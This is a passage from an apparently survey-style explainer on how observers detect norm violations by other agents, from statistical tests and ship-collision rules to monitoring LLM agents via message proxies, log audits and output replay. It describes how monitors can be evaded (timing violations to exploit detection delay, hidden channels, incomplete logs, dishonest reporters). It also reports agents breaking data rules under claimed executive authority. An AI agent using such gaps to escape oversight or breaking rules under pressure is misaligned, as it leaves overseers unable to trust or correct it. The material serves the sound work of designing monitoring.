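### Watching many agents at once

An observer with 20 counterparts has 20 chances of a false alarm. To keep the chance of accusing at least one compliant counterpart at 1%, it can raise the threshold for each from 100 to 20/0.01 = 2,000. Detection time depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so this adds only a few contests. The bound for a counterpart that yields 60% of the time rises from 12 contests to about 17.

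Gauthier and colleagues also use a less strict standard, the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accusations that are false. The observer finds the largest k for which at least k counterparts have wealth of 2,000/k or more, and accuses those counterparts. A single counterpart must still reach 2,000 to be accused alone, but four can be accused together once each has reached 500. If every counterpart complies, any accusation is false, so the chance of making one is still at most 1%.

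This guarantee holds only if the observer stops all the bets when it makes its first accusations and uses every counterpart's wealth at that time. It can't let some bets continue and add later accusations under the same 1% limit.

In the rock-paper-scissors simulation, with α at 20%, this method took 1,248 rounds on average to raise its first alarm, compared with 2,025 for the stricter one. Adding a screening step cut these averages to 802 and 1,438 rounds. The program used the first 50 rounds to choose the ten most suspicious of the 60 combinations of player and alternative move, then tested only those on later rounds. The guarantee still holds because choosing and testing use separate rounds, but the program may discard a real deviation during screening.

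### The experiments

Gauthier and colleagues first checked the payoff test in a game with two players and two actions each. Both players followed the equilibrium for 4,000 rounds. The limit on the false alarm rate, α, was 20%, and the bet size, λ, was 0.05. The test raised a false alarm in three of 300 runs (1%). The rate rose with larger bets, reaching 15.3% when λ was 0.4, but it stayed below the limit in all 12 settings they tried.

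In the next experiment, both players deviated slightly, so that each could have gained about 0.033 per round by switching to one of its actions. The false-discovery method never raised its alarm later than the stricter method and was 1.15 times as fast on average. In separate runs where switching would have gained more, larger bets always led to faster detection, even when λ was well above the recommended value of η. That value is meant to guard against the least favourable payoffs, and the payoffs in these runs were much more favourable.

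The researchers ran the policy test on harder games. In one, grid soccer, an attacker on a small grid tries to carry a ball past a defender whose moves sometimes fail. The researchers computed an equilibrium policy for the attacker and mixed it with a timid one that was 90% less likely to move towards the goal. They varied the weight ε on the timid policy from 0.05 to 0.5 and ran 150 trials at each value, with a threshold of 20. Detection time grew in proportion to 1/ε², as the theory predicts, so halving ε made detection take about four times as long. The researchers fitted the height of the theoretical curve to the result at ε = 0.5, so the match is evidence for the predicted rate of growth but not for the exact times.

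They also had to raise every action's probability in the equilibrium policy to at least 1% before testing it. The original policy gave some actions a probability of zero, and a single such action would have made M infinite. An observer that treats any action as impossible for a compliant agent faces the same problem, because one recording error would be enough to make it certain that a compliant agent had broken the norms.

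In the predator-prey game, three predators hunted one prey on a ten-by-ten grid. The norm was to move at random, and one suspect mixed random moves with chasing. The monitor didn't know how much weight the suspect put on chasing, so it split its money equally among five guesses from 0.1 to 0.9. Detection time again grew as 1/ε², including when the true weight was not one of the guesses.

One sample game shows why the observer should check continuously. The monitor's wealth passed the threshold of 20 on the eighth move, reaching 30. A single move away from the prey then cut it to 8. An observer that checked only at the end of the 11-move record would have seen a value below 8 and raised no alarm, while one that checked after every move would already have rejected compliance, with the same guarantee.

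### What the guarantee assumes

The detection times assume that the counterpart deviates in the same way from the start. Like a posterior without forgetting, the test is slow to detect a counterpart that complies at first and then stops. After 100 yields in a row, M needs 25 consecutive refusals to reach 100. The limit on false alarms still holds, but a counterpart that knows about the test could time its violations to exploit this delay.

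Change-detection methods, such as the CUSUM chart E. S. Page published in 1954, avoid the delay by never letting the running total fall below its starting point. In the queue, that means resetting M to 1 whenever it drops lower, so three consecutive refusals are always enough to raise an alarm. But each reset raises M without new evidence of a violation, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. A compliant counterpart will eventually slip three times in a row, so the observer can make false alarms rare but can't limit the chance that one ever happens.

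The policy test also requires correct probabilities for compliant behaviour, given the history. If a network fault makes a compliant counterpart slip three times in a row, M reaches 512. The 1% limit doesn't cover this case, because it holds only if the slip rate is 5% in every contest, including those that follow a slip. An observer that knows slips come in clusters has to include that in π₀.

The payoff test doesn't require a target policy, but the observer must know what each agent would have earned from actions it didn't take. The test also assumes that agents draw their joint actions from the same distribution in every round, which rules out strategies that respond to earlier moves. The case where the observer knows neither the policy nor the payoffs is an open problem, according to Gauthier and colleagues. They also leave open how learning agents would react to alarms, which matters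 when an alarm triggers punishment.

### What a posterior offers instead

When the observer compares one compliant policy with one alternative, M is also the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of non-compliance. If the prior probability of compliance is 0.8, an M of 100 gives odds of 25 to 1, or a 96% probability of non-compliance.

The anytime-valid test limits the share of compliant counterparts that the observer ever accuses, whatever the observer's prior. The posterior gives the probability that a particular counterpart complies, but Patra and Jha stress that such probabilities are only as reliable as the prior and the model behind them.

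Suppose the observer raises an alarm whenever the posterior probability of compliance falls below 5%. With a prior of 0.8, that happens when M reaches 76, and by Ville's inequality the observer falsely accuses at most 1.3% of compliant agents. With a prior of 0.2, M only has to reach 4.75, and the limit rises to 21%. An observer with the lower prior could therefore accuse about a fifth of compliant agents even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

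Even with a low false-alarm rate, many accusations can be wrong if violations are rare. Suppose the observer meets 1,000 counterparts and only ten don't comply. A test with a 1% false-alarm limit will eventually catch those ten if its bets suit how they behave, but it may also accuse nearly ten of the 990 that comply, so up to half of its accusations could be false. An observer with the correct prior of 0.99 for compliance would still put the probability of compliance at about 50% when M was 100, and wouldn't be 95% sure of a violation until M reached about 1,900.

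## How is compliance inferred from the movement of ships, cars and robots?

In the job queue, the observer sees at once whether the counterpart yields or refuses, but an officer watching another ship on radar must infer from a series of positions whether it is giving way. In other respects, movement makes compliance easier to judge. Sensors can measure a counterpart's position without its help. Physics limits what the counterpart can do next, since a loaded ship can't stop or turn round in a few seconds. Traffic rules also mostly concern angles, distances and speeds, so a program can calculate which rule applies and which movements it permits.

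### Who gives way at sea

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as the COLREGs, date from 1972. For two ships under power, their duties depend mainly on the angle at which they meet. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, turn these duties into formulas:

- **Overtaking:** a faster ship that approaches another from behind must keep clear. "Behind" means more than 22.5° aft of the line that points straight out from the other ship's side.
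- **Head-on:** both ships turn to starboard (right), so that they pass with their port (left) sides facing.
- **Crossing:** the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and should not cross ahead of it.

The crossing rule is a convention, because giving way to ships on the port side would work equally well if everyone did it. The give-way ship must act early and change its course or speed enough for the other ship to notice. The other ship, called the stand-on ship, must keep its course and speed. If the give-way ship does nothing, the stand-on ship must eventually act, so a ship's duties can change during an encounter.

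The written rules give no figures for "early" or "readily apparent". Woerner and colleagues take their figures from court rulings, which have required turns of at least 35°, and from common practice, where 30° is often enough. Custom sometimes overrides the written rules. Small craft generally keep out of the way of large merchant ships, even when the small craft have the right of way. If the merchant ship holds its course in such a case, an observer that knows only the written rules would class it as non-compliant, although the small boat's skipper expected it to hold its course.

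An observer can also apply the wrong rule. By default, Woerner and colleagues treat a meeting as head-on if each ship lies within 13° of the other's bow. The rule depends on which way a ship points, but radar shows which way it travels. If a ship moves through the water at 5 metres per second and a current of 1 metre per second pushes it sideways, the two directions differ by 11°. An observer relying on radar could therefore expect both ships to turn when only one has to give way.

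### Grading a ship's track

Woerner and colleagues score each ship from 0 to 100% on every rule that applied to it. A give-way ship loses more of its score the longer it waits. If the evaluator sets the maximum deduction for delay at 50%, a ship that detects another at 8 km and turns at 2 km loses 37.5%. A stand-on ship loses nothing for a course change of up to 2°, 25 points for 16°, and 50 points for 30° or more. The program makes an exception for a stand-on ship that has to manoeuvre to avoid an imminent collision.

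A separate safety score depends on how close the ships came and which way they were pointing at the time. Passing ahead of another ship is more dangerous than passing behind it at the same distance. The two scores can differ because a ship may follow the rules and still pass too close, or break them and pass far away.

The scores depend heavily on the evaluator's settings. With the defaults in the published pseudocode, a give-way ship that keeps its speed and turns 13° loses nothing for the size of its turn, but one that turns 11° loses about two-thirds of its score. Both turns are far smaller than the 30° that sailors expect. Evaluators can change the settings, but two evaluators who choose different settings could grade the same track very differently.

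A score of 60% measures how closely one track matched the rules, not the chance that the ship is compliant. To estimate that chance, the observer would still need to know how often compliant and non-compliant ships get such scores. Woerner and colleagues designed the program as a road test for autonomous vessels, with a neutral observer on shore and perfect position data. An observer on another ship isn't neutral and doesn't have perfect position data.

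### Estimating position and intent together

In *Probabilistic Intent Inference for Predicting the Compliance with COLREGs*, Cho, Kim and Kim start from noisy measurements of distance and bearing. Their simulated sensor has a typical bearing error of 5°. At five nautical miles, that error shifts the other ship's apparent position by about 800 metres, so no single measurement can show whether the ship has begun to turn.

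Their model is a chain. A ship's intent, to comply or to violate, affects its acceleration, which changes its position and velocity, which in turn produce the measurement. Write I for intent, a for acceleration, x for position and velocity, and z for the measured position. The observer updates its belief by

P(xₜ, Iₜ | z₁, …, zₜ) ∝ P(zₜ | xₜ) × Σ P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, aₜ) × P(aₜ | xₜ₋₁, Iₜ) × P(Iₜ | Iₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ₋₁, Iₜ₋₁ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

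The sum (an integral for continuous quantities) runs over the acceleration, the previous position and velocity, and the previous intent, all of which are unknown to the observer. The term P(aₜ | xₜ₋₁, Iₜ) encodes the COLREGs. It has the same role as the policies π₀ and π₁ in the queue, except that here the observer must also infer the action. The term P(Iₜ | Iₜ₋₁) lets the ship's intent change, so that old evidence doesn't outweigh new behaviour.

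A computer can't solve this formula exactly, so Cho and colleagues approximate it with 10,000 particles. Each particle is one guess at the ship's position, velocity and intent. Once a second, the program gives each particle an acceleration that fits the guessed intent, moves it forward, and weights it by how well it matches the new measurement. The probability of compliance is the share of the total weight held by particles in which the ship intends to comply.

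Cho and colleagues tested the method on simulated crossings. When the program had to return a verdict of compliance or violation every time, it was right in 88% of cases. They then let it return no verdict when the probability of compliance was between 0.4 and 0.6. Precision, the share of its verdicts that were right, rose to 98%, but recall, the share of all cases that it judged correctly, fell to 66%. The program was wrong in about 1% of cases and gave no verdict in about a third.

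Its accuracy for give-way ships was 88% without the undecided zone. The paper reports 98% for stand-on ships, but the combined result implies about 90%. The tests were easier than a real encounter because only two ships were present and the observing ship never manoeuvred.

An observer can also do the reverse and use the rules to work out where another agent is. *The Constitutional Filter* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2024) represents an agent's presumed rules as a logic program in which facts have probabilities. For a drone, the program might include a 95% probability that a certain point lies over a park. For ships, the paper uses a map of New York's harbour with land, waterways, anchorages and depths.

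An ordinary tracking filter predicts a vessel's position from its motion, then corrects the prediction with a measurement. The Constitutional Filter adds a step that gives more weight to positions where the vessel would probably be following the rules. Suppose that, after the radar measurement, a vessel is equally likely to be in a channel or over a sandbank. If the probability of following the rules is 0.95 in the channel and 0.10 over the sandbank, this step raises the probability that the vessel is in the channel from 50% to about 90%.

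The filter also estimates how reliably each vessel follows the rules. If a vessel does not comply, the rules lose their influence and the filter tracks it in the ordinary way. Kohaut and colleagues report that their method improved tracking on real marine traffic data and performed as well as the ordinary filter when the assumed rules were wrong.

But the filtered track is poor evidence of compliance. In the example, the filter puts the vessel in the channel with 90% probability only because it was built on the assumption that vessels usually obey the rules. An observer that then counted this position as evidence of compliance would be using the assumption twice. Cho and colleagues' program avoids this by keeping both hypotheses and comparing how well each predicts the raw measurements.

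### Hidden obstacles that excuse a violation

A ship, car or robot may manoeuvre for a good reason that the observer can't see. Courts accept, for example, that a stand-on ship may slow down to take a pilot on board. Fagiolini, Valenti and colleagues, in *Decentralized Intrusion Detection For Secure Cooperative Multi–Agent Systems*, designed a monitor that allows for such reasons. It looks for the smallest number of hidden vehicles that would make the observed behaviour legal, and reports a violation only if no possible number would.

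Their example is a highway with two lanes and four manoeuvres: drive fast, slow down, move left and move right. A car may move left only to overtake a car close ahead, and only if the left lane is clear. It must move back as soon as the right lane is clear. The observer, in a car behind, sees one car but not everything around it, and the area it can't see has room for one more:

| What the observed car does | Legal if no car is hidden | Legal if one car is hidden | Verdict |
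|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast in the right lane | Drive fast | Not needed | Correct |
| Moves left | Drive fast | Drive fast or move left | Correct |
| Drives fast in the left lane while the right lane is clear | Move right | Move right | Faulty |

The lane change looks like a violation because the observer can see nothing to overtake, but the monitor accepts it because a slow car just out of sight would explain it. Once the driver has reached the left lane, the observer can see that the right lane is clear. A hidden car elsewhere wouldn't permit the driver to stay on the left, so staying there can't be excused.

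An observer that accepts every possible excuse for a robot's behaviour can excuse a violator. *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Societies of Robots* (Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi, 2011) therefore uses three verdicts. A robot is uncooperative if nothing in the area hidden from the observer could make its behaviour legal, and uncertain if only some of the things that might be there would make it legal. It is cooperative if the observer can establish that it followed the rules.

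In their warehouse example, forklifts must give way to others approaching from the right. A faulty or hijacked forklift brakes for another that isn't there. An observer that can't see the whole area to the braking forklift's right can conclude only that the braking was legal if another forklift was there. Seeing the same thing happen again doesn't remove this uncertainty.

A probabilistic observer could also judge the stops together. Suppose that another forklift is behind a given blind corner 20% of the time, independently at each corner. A compliant forklift would then have a reason to brake at each of ten corners only about once in ten million times. Ten justified stops are therefore implausible, even though any one of them is plausible. But this observer needs to know how often corners are occupied, whereas the monitor needs only the rules and the geometry.

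Other observers in different positions can help. In another highway example, a car stays in the left lane although the right lane is free, and four nearby cars watch it. None of the four can see the whole right lane, so each concludes that the driver may be staying left because of a car hidden from that observer. The four then exchange maps and keep only the places where every map allows for a hidden car. Suppose one observer can't see from 0 to 40 metres and another can't see from 30 to 60. A hidden car could only be between 30 and 40 metres, and a third observer with a clear view of that stretch can rule it out.

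In the simulation, two of the cars detected the violation after two rounds of messages, and the others detected it in the next round. Fagiolini and colleagues prove that such a group always reaches the same verdict as a central observer with all the maps, provided that every member can pass messages to every other, directly or through intermediaries. This takes at most as many rounds as there are links between the two members furthest apart.

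The proof assumes that everyone reports honestly. A dishonest observer could protect a violator by falsely claiming to see a car in the right lane, or incriminate a compliant driver by claiming that an occupied lane was empty. The researchers leave dishonest reports to future work.

Sensor error can also hide violations. The monitor's tolerance must be at least as large as its measurement error, and it accepts any deviation within that tolerance. Fagiolini and colleagues consider a forklift that has been tampered with so that it accelerates too slowly. Its deviation is proportional to the gap between its current speed and its top speed, so a forklift already at top speed moves as it should, however badly its acceleration has been altered.

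### Sharing the work of avoiding a collision

People and robots crossing a hall have no equivalent of the COLREGs for deciding who should move. ORCA, a common planning method for robots, assumes that each of the two will do half the avoiding. *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a running estimate, α, of the other agent's share. An α of 0 means that the other agent ignores the robot, and an α of 1 means that the other agent does all the avoiding.

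The robot first calculates u, the smallest change in the two agents' relative velocity that would prevent a collision. It then makes a fraction 1 − α of that change and leaves the rest to the other agent. Suppose avoiding a pedestrian requires a change of 0.4 metres per second, and the pedestrian contributes only 0.1. If the robot assumes equal shares, it contributes 0.2, and the total change is 0.1 too small. If it uses the correct α of 0.25, it contributes 0.3, and they pass safely.

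To estimate α, the robot compares the pedestrian's latest change in velocity with u:

e = tanh(ε × (|part of the velocity change along u| / |u| − ½))

The result, e, is positive if the pedestrian has just made more than half of the required change, and negative if less. The constant ε sets how strongly e responds. The robot combines e with its previous estimate and a built-in bias, which acts as a prior. An attention variable grows as the predicted collision gets nearer. The estimate stays near its starting value while attention is low, but once attention passes a threshold, a middling estimate becomes unstable and moves towards either cooperation or non-cooperation, so the robot commits to a judgement as the collision approaches.

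The formula uses the size of the velocity change along u but ignores its direction. A pedestrian who swerved into the robot's path would therefore look as cooperative as one who swerved away. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nobody tries to cause a collision. A pedestrian who turns towards a shop door at the right moment would also appear to be making way for the robot.

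In simulation, robots using the method collided when they started with a wrong prior about how much the other agent would cooperate. Two robots that each expected little cooperation collided head-on because they took too long to correct their estimates. A robot that expected a lot of cooperation collided with an agent that ignored it. Robots that started with an even prior avoided both collisions.

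The researchers also compared AVOCADO with four other planners, including ORCA, in simulated groups of 10 to 25 agents. They varied the share of agents that cooperated from almost none to all, and ran 128 random scenarios for each combination of group size and cooperation. Overall, AVOCADO had the highest rates of reaching the goal without a collision. ORCA took more risks among agents that ignored the robots, because it assumed they would do half of the avoiding. When every agent used ORCA and had to cross the same circle, the symmetry left them deadlocked.

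The best prior expectation of cooperation depended on the traffic. Of four versions of AVOCADO, the one that expected the least cooperation did best when robots had to cross a stream of agents that ignored them, but worst in most of the circle scenarios.

The researchers then ran 33 trials in a six-by-six-metre arena with three real robots and up to three pedestrians at a time, 19 people in all. The pedestrians knew where to go but had no instructions about how to treat the robots. In one trial, a pedestrian stepped aside and the robot kept going straight. In another, the pedestrians didn't make way, so the robots had to avoid them. The trials show that the method can adapt to people, but they don't show how well it would work with a robot's own sensors, because a system of 12 cameras tracked everyone's position.

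Cooperation in this sense is different from compliance. The COLREGs require a stand-on ship to keep its course and speed, yet AVOCADO would give a ship that did so an α near 0. A stand-on ship that swerved to help would break the rule and get a higher α. The estimate helps an agent decide how far to move, but it is evidence about compliance only if the observer also knows what share of the avoidance the norm assigns to each agent.

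### Late turns and the observer's own movement

Until a give-way ship turns, it looks the same as one that never will. But as the distance shrinks, the lack of a turn becomes evidence in itself. Suppose that two ships detect each other at 8 km, and that compliant give-way ships are equally likely to turn at any distance between 8 km and 2 km. A non-compliant ship never turns. If the observer's prior probability of compliance is 0.8 and the other ship holds its course, the probability changes as follows:

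| Distance | Chance that a compliant ship has not yet turned | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 100% | 0.80 |
| 4 km | 33% | 0.57 |
| 3 km | 17% | 0.40 |
| 2.5 km | 8% | 0.25 |

If the ships approach each other at 10 metres per second, the observer still thinks compliance more likely than not at 4 km, when they are less than seven minutes from meeting. At 2.5 km, about four minutes remain. A turn that late would rule out the possibility that the other ship never turns, but whether it counts as compliance depends on the limit the observer sets for "early".

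The observer's own movement also affects this evidence. If the observer is the stand-on ship and turns away at 6 km to be safe, the other ship no longer has a duty to act because there is no risk of collision, so the observer never learns whether it would have given way. The observer's turn can also change the angle between the ships, so that a different rule seems to apply. Woerner and colleagues count it as a failure if a program overtaking another ship starts to treat the encounter as a crossing, because the COLREGs forbid that change of roles. An observer should likewise keep using the roles the ships had when the encounter began.

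An observer's own bad manoeuvre can make another ship's correct behaviour look hostile. In a crossing, the give-way ship normally turns to starboard to pass behind the stand-on ship. If the stand-on ship turns to port at the same time, it moves into the other ship's new path, and that ship then appears to be heading for it. Under the COLREGs, a stand-on ship in a crossing should not turn to port for a ship on its port side.

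A similar error can occur when a robot's initial estimate is that a pedestrian won't cooperate. The robot does all the avoiding itself, so even a considerate pedestrian has no need to move out of the way. AVOCADO then measures no change in the pedestrian's velocity and treats this as a lack of cooperation, which seems to confirm the initial estimate. To avoid the error, the observer must compare the pedestrian's behaviour with what a cooperative person would have done given the robot's own movement.

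A stand-on ship that keeps its course and speed gets clearer evidence of whether the other ship is giving way, because any change in the encounter must come from the other ship or from wind and current. But it can't wait indefinitely. Courts have repeatedly found stand-on ships partly at fault for failing to manoeuvre before a collision, usually assigning them 25% of the blame.

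## What changes when the actions are messages, bids, tool calls or code?

A ship travelling at 10 metres per second can move at most 600 metres in a minute, so an officer who looks away for a minute still knows roughly where to find it. An agent that acts through software has no such limit. Its last hundred tool calls (requests that make another program do something, such as send money or read a file) may all have been small payments, and the next one can empty the account. Those earlier calls affect how probable that is, but nothing makes it impossible.

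Ships also move in the open, whereas agents can exchange messages through channels that the observer doesn't know exist. For example, two bidders in an auction could privately agree which of them will bid low, and the auctioneer would see only their bids.

An observer that sees every message still has to work out what each one does, because an agent can word the same act in many ways. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of language models bargain in free text. A program looked for the word "ACCEPT" on a line of its own and counted three of 30 negotiations as failures. The researchers read those three transcripts and found that two had ended in agreement. One agent called the split "the agreed-upon allocation" without using the required word, and another put the word on the same line as the split.

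The opposite problem arises when the same act has different meanings in different contexts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes an agent that arranges a family's trip and has access to a passport. Sending the passport to the consulate that issues the visa is part of the job, but sending it to an address from a malicious email is a breach. The two calls differ only in the recipient, so an observer that doesn't know the consulate's address can't tell which is which.

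Some violations don't show in the output. A salary report looks the same whether or not the agent checked that the requester was entitled to see it. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "omission blindness" for the failure of output-only tests to detect such skipped steps.

These actions can also leave less time to respond. When a give-way ship holds its course, the other ship has several minutes to act, but an agent that emails a passport to a stranger does the harm immediately. A test that needs three violations before it raises an alarm would be too late to prevent it.

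Finally, the agent behind a name can change. An agent's record supports a prediction about its next action only if the same policy produces both. An operator can replace the language model behind an agent overnight, and Albayaydh and Zhao point out that the agent's messages may not reveal the change. An agent with a bad record may also be able to register under a new name.

### What hidden actions cost

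Game theorists use the term imperfect monitoring for situations in which the observer sees only noisy or partial signs of what the counterpart chose. Write o for what the observer sees, and O(o | a, h) for the probability of seeing it when the counterpart takes action a after history h. If the counterpart follows policy π, the probability of the observation is

P(o | h) = Σ O(o | a, h) × π(a | h)

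where the sum runs over the possible actions. The observer calculates this for compliance and for non-compliance, and uses the ratio of the two as its likelihood ratio.

Suppose the observer now supervises the job queue by reading a message log that shows only 30% of the counterpart's refusals to yield. In the other 70%, the counterpart arranges privately with the scheduler to keep the slot, and the log shows an ordinary yield. A compliant counterpart that refuses in 5% of contests then appears to refuse in 1.5%, and a non-compliant one that refuses in 40% appears to refuse in 12%.

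A refusal in the log is still eight times as probable from a non-compliant counterpart, so each one the observer sees is as strong as before. But refusals appear less often, and an apparent yield now favours compliance by a factor of only 1.12 instead of 1.58. The KL divergence falls, and the upper bound on the average detection time rises:

| Share of refusals that the log shows | KL divergence | Upper bound on average detection time |
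|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.556 | 12 contests |
| 60% | 0.314 | 21 contests |
| 30% | 0.150 | 44 contests |
| 10% | 0.049 | 137 contests |

This delay comes mostly from missing the refusals rather than mistaking them for yields. Even if the log recorded 30% of contests correctly and left visible gaps for the rest, the bound would still be 40 contests.

These figures assume that the observer knows what share of refusals it sees. If it wrongly believes that the log is complete, a non-compliant counterpart will appear to yield in 88% of contests. This is above the 82% at which an observer comparing the two original policies becomes almost certain of compliance, so more evidence makes the observer more confident that the counterpart complies.

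An observer that doesn't know what share of refusals the log shows can allow for the possibility that it shows them all, in which case a compliant counterpart would appear to refuse up to 5% of the time. This keeps the limit on false alarms, but the bound rises to about 145 contests even with well-chosen bets. If the log shows only one refusal in eight, the observer can't tell the two types apart however long it reads, because a non-compliant counterpart appears to refuse in 5% of contests, just as a compliant one would in a complete log.

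### Working out what nobody saw

An observer can sometimes recover a hidden action from what came before and after it. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) presents a monitor that does this using logic rather than probabilities.

In one example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies. Only some corridors have cameras. Robots 1, 2 and 3 start in offices A, D and E. In the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from A to B, while the other two use corridors without cameras. In the second step, a camera records robot 3 moving from A to B. Robot 3 must therefore have broken the norm in the first step by moving from E to A when robot 1 occupied A.

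Robot 2 also broke it. From D, the robot could have gone only to A or E, and both were occupied at the start of the step, so the monitor can establish the violation without determining which way it went.

A monitor that sees only some of the agents' actions can still prove that an agent did something forbidden or carried out a duty, because one sighting is enough. To prove that no agent did the forbidden thing, or that nobody carried out the duty, it has to account for every agent's action. Otherwise its verdict is "unknown", like the "uncertain" verdict for forklifts at blind corners.

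In simulations with cameras in 40% of the corridors and up to 250 robots, a monitor that used only what the cameras saw detected 31% of violations. One that also reconstructed hidden moves detected 52%. Criado and Such then generated random sets of actions and norms for up to 500 agents, and varied the number of possible actions:

| Possible actions | Violations detected from sightings alone | Violations detected with reconstruction |
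|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 98% |
| 8 | 49% | 82% |
| 32 | 35% | 51% |
| 128 | 31% | 39% |

Reconstruction helps less as the number of possible actions grows, because more actions fit what the monitor saw. An agent that can write any message has far more than 128 options. But the consequences of a hidden act may still be visible. In Criado and Such's example, the authorities can't observe a black-market sale but can detect the money laundering that follows.

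The monitor also needs an accurate model of its surroundings. It assumes that every action has a fixed effect and that nothing changes unless an agent acts. Those assumptions suit robots in corridors better than online services, where a price may change or a hotel may cancel a booking without the agents doing anything.

### Checking messages before delivery

Software designers can decide in advance what form an action must take, which isn't possible for ships at sea. Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through two standards. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 to let agents find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. Both standards specify how messages travel, but neither ensures that a negotiation is efficient or honest.

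Albayaydh and Zhao add a proxy, a program that stands between two agents and checks each message before passing it on. Every message must have a type, such as "offer", "accept" or "bid", and a fixed set of fields, so whether a message counts as an acceptance no longer depends on its wording. The proxy also enforces rules about the order of events. For example, it must not show a sealed bid to other bidders before the auction closes, and no agent may change a deadline once the task has begun.

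If a message breaks one of these rules, the proxy returns it to the sender with an error, so the other agent never receives it. This deals with the problem of acts that are complete before anyone can respond. The proxy delivers messages that are legal but odd, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, and marks them for later study.

The researchers tested the proxy with two Llama models, running 30 negotiations in each condition. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued a different good more, so an equal split achieved only 75% of the best possible joint value. With free text, 90% of the smaller model's negotiations and 93% of the larger model's counted as successes. With typed messages, all of them did, with or without the proxy's checks.

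The checks mainly made the results more consistent. The standard deviation of the efficiency score fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for the smaller model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the larger one, though the larger model's drop is small enough to be due to chance. Average efficiency barely changed, rising from 76% to 78% for one model and falling from 84% to 83% for the other.

The auction experiment shows what such checks can't detect. Three agents bid for one item, which is worth 40, 65 and 90 to them. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it wins, so it can never do better than by bidding what the item is worth to it. Economists call such an auction strategy-proof.

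The right agent won all 30 auctions with both models. The winner bid exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. As long as the next bidder bid its true value of 65, these errors cost the winner nothing, so an observer who saw only the winner and the price could not have told the models apart.

The proxy was active throughout the auction experiment. It can check that a bid has the right form and that the bidder hasn't changed it since committing to it, but it can't check that the bid is truthful, because the bidder's valuation is private. The researchers could measure truthfulness only because they had assigned the valuations themselves. A strategy-proof auction gives an agent a reason to bid truthfully, but a particular model may not act on that reason, and a different model may behave differently.

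Measuring truthfulness also depended on reading the bids correctly. In an earlier run, Llama 4 Scout appeared less truthful because the researchers' program took the first number in each reply as the bid, even when the reply began with numbered steps of reasoning.

### Scoring the whole record

Many norms concern how an agent does a job, so checking single messages isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues built MAC-Bench, a test that scores an agent's entire record of tool calls and their results against written rules. Language models extracted 847 rules from sources such as European and Chinese data-protection law, the EU's AI Act and common security standards. Other models then wrote tasks that were easier to finish by breaking a rule, and built simulated databases, file systems and online services that logged every action.

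An auditor checks the log for violations of each rule that applies. The violation score for a run is

violation = Σ w × v / Σ w

where v is 1 if the agent broke the rule and 0 if it didn't, and w is the rule's severity. The compliance rate is 1 minus the average of these scores, so a rate of 35% means that the agent kept about a third of the applicable rules, weighted by severity. It doesn't mean that a third of the runs were free of violations.

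Without pressure, the six models in one comparison had compliance rates between 94% and 99%. A message that claimed a senior executive's authority lowered the rate by an average of 49 percentage points. In a test that combined authority with urgency across 12 models, GPT-5 completed 98.2% of its tasks but had a compliance rate of only 35.2%. Claude 3 had the highest compliance rate, 52.1%, and completed 91.4% of its tasks. An observer that judged these agents by task completion would have thought nearly all of them reliable.

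The same model also behaved differently in different arrangements. Under combined pressure, GPT-4o's compliance rate was 72.1% when it worked alone, reasoning before each action, and 38.5% when it worked in a hierarchy of agents that delegated tasks to one another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent in the hierarchy attended to its own sub-task and that none attended to the rules as a whole. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, but it means that a model's record in one arrangement is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

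All these models now have successors, and the tasks deliberately make success conflict with compliance, so the figures don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The auditor can be a fixed program or a language model, and the published rates don't separate the two. Whether language models can judge such records reliably is a separate question.

A log reveals an omission only if it would have recorded the missing act. Suppose that a compliant agent always checks for consent before it opens a file and a non-compliant one never does. If the log records every check, one missing entry proves a violation. If the log loses 10% of entries, a missing entry only lowers the observer's probability that the agent is compliant from, say, 0.8 to 0.29. MAC-Bench avoids this problem because its designers built the whole environment. An observer in a real company relies on logs designed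 for other purposes, which may not record some of the agent's actions.

### Recomputing an output

An observer can check whether a counterpart still runs the model it claims to run by repeating part of the computation. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. With the same model, settings, random seed, software and hardware, the output is always the same. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) uses this to check a text without regenerating all of it. A validator gives an identical model the prompt and the first part of the text, has it generate the next short stretch, and compares that stretch with the original.

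In their test, generating a 792-token answer took 32.1 seconds, and checking its last 50 tokens took 2.6 seconds, about a twelfth as long. One such check will usually expose an agent that used a cheaper model for the whole answer. An agent that changed only a few sentences is harder to catch. If a text has k segments, of which f are false, and each of q validators checks r segments at random, then

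P(detection) = 1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r segments from k. With 20 segments, two of them false, ten validators that check two segments each detect the change 88.5% of the time.

However, using those ten validators spreads the work without reducing the total. They check 20 segments between them, as many as the whole text contains. One validator could check every segment with about the same total work and be certain to find the change. It could also reach 88.9% by checking 13 segments, because it would never check the same one twice.

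The method also needs identical equipment. When Chong and colleagues generated a text on one model of graphics processor and checked it on another, tiny rounding differences made the check fail. An observer using a different processor would therefore accuse an honest counterpart. A successful check shows only that the claimed model produced the text from the stated prompt, so the counterpart in the queue could run the claimed model and still refuse to yield.

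### Auditing a bill

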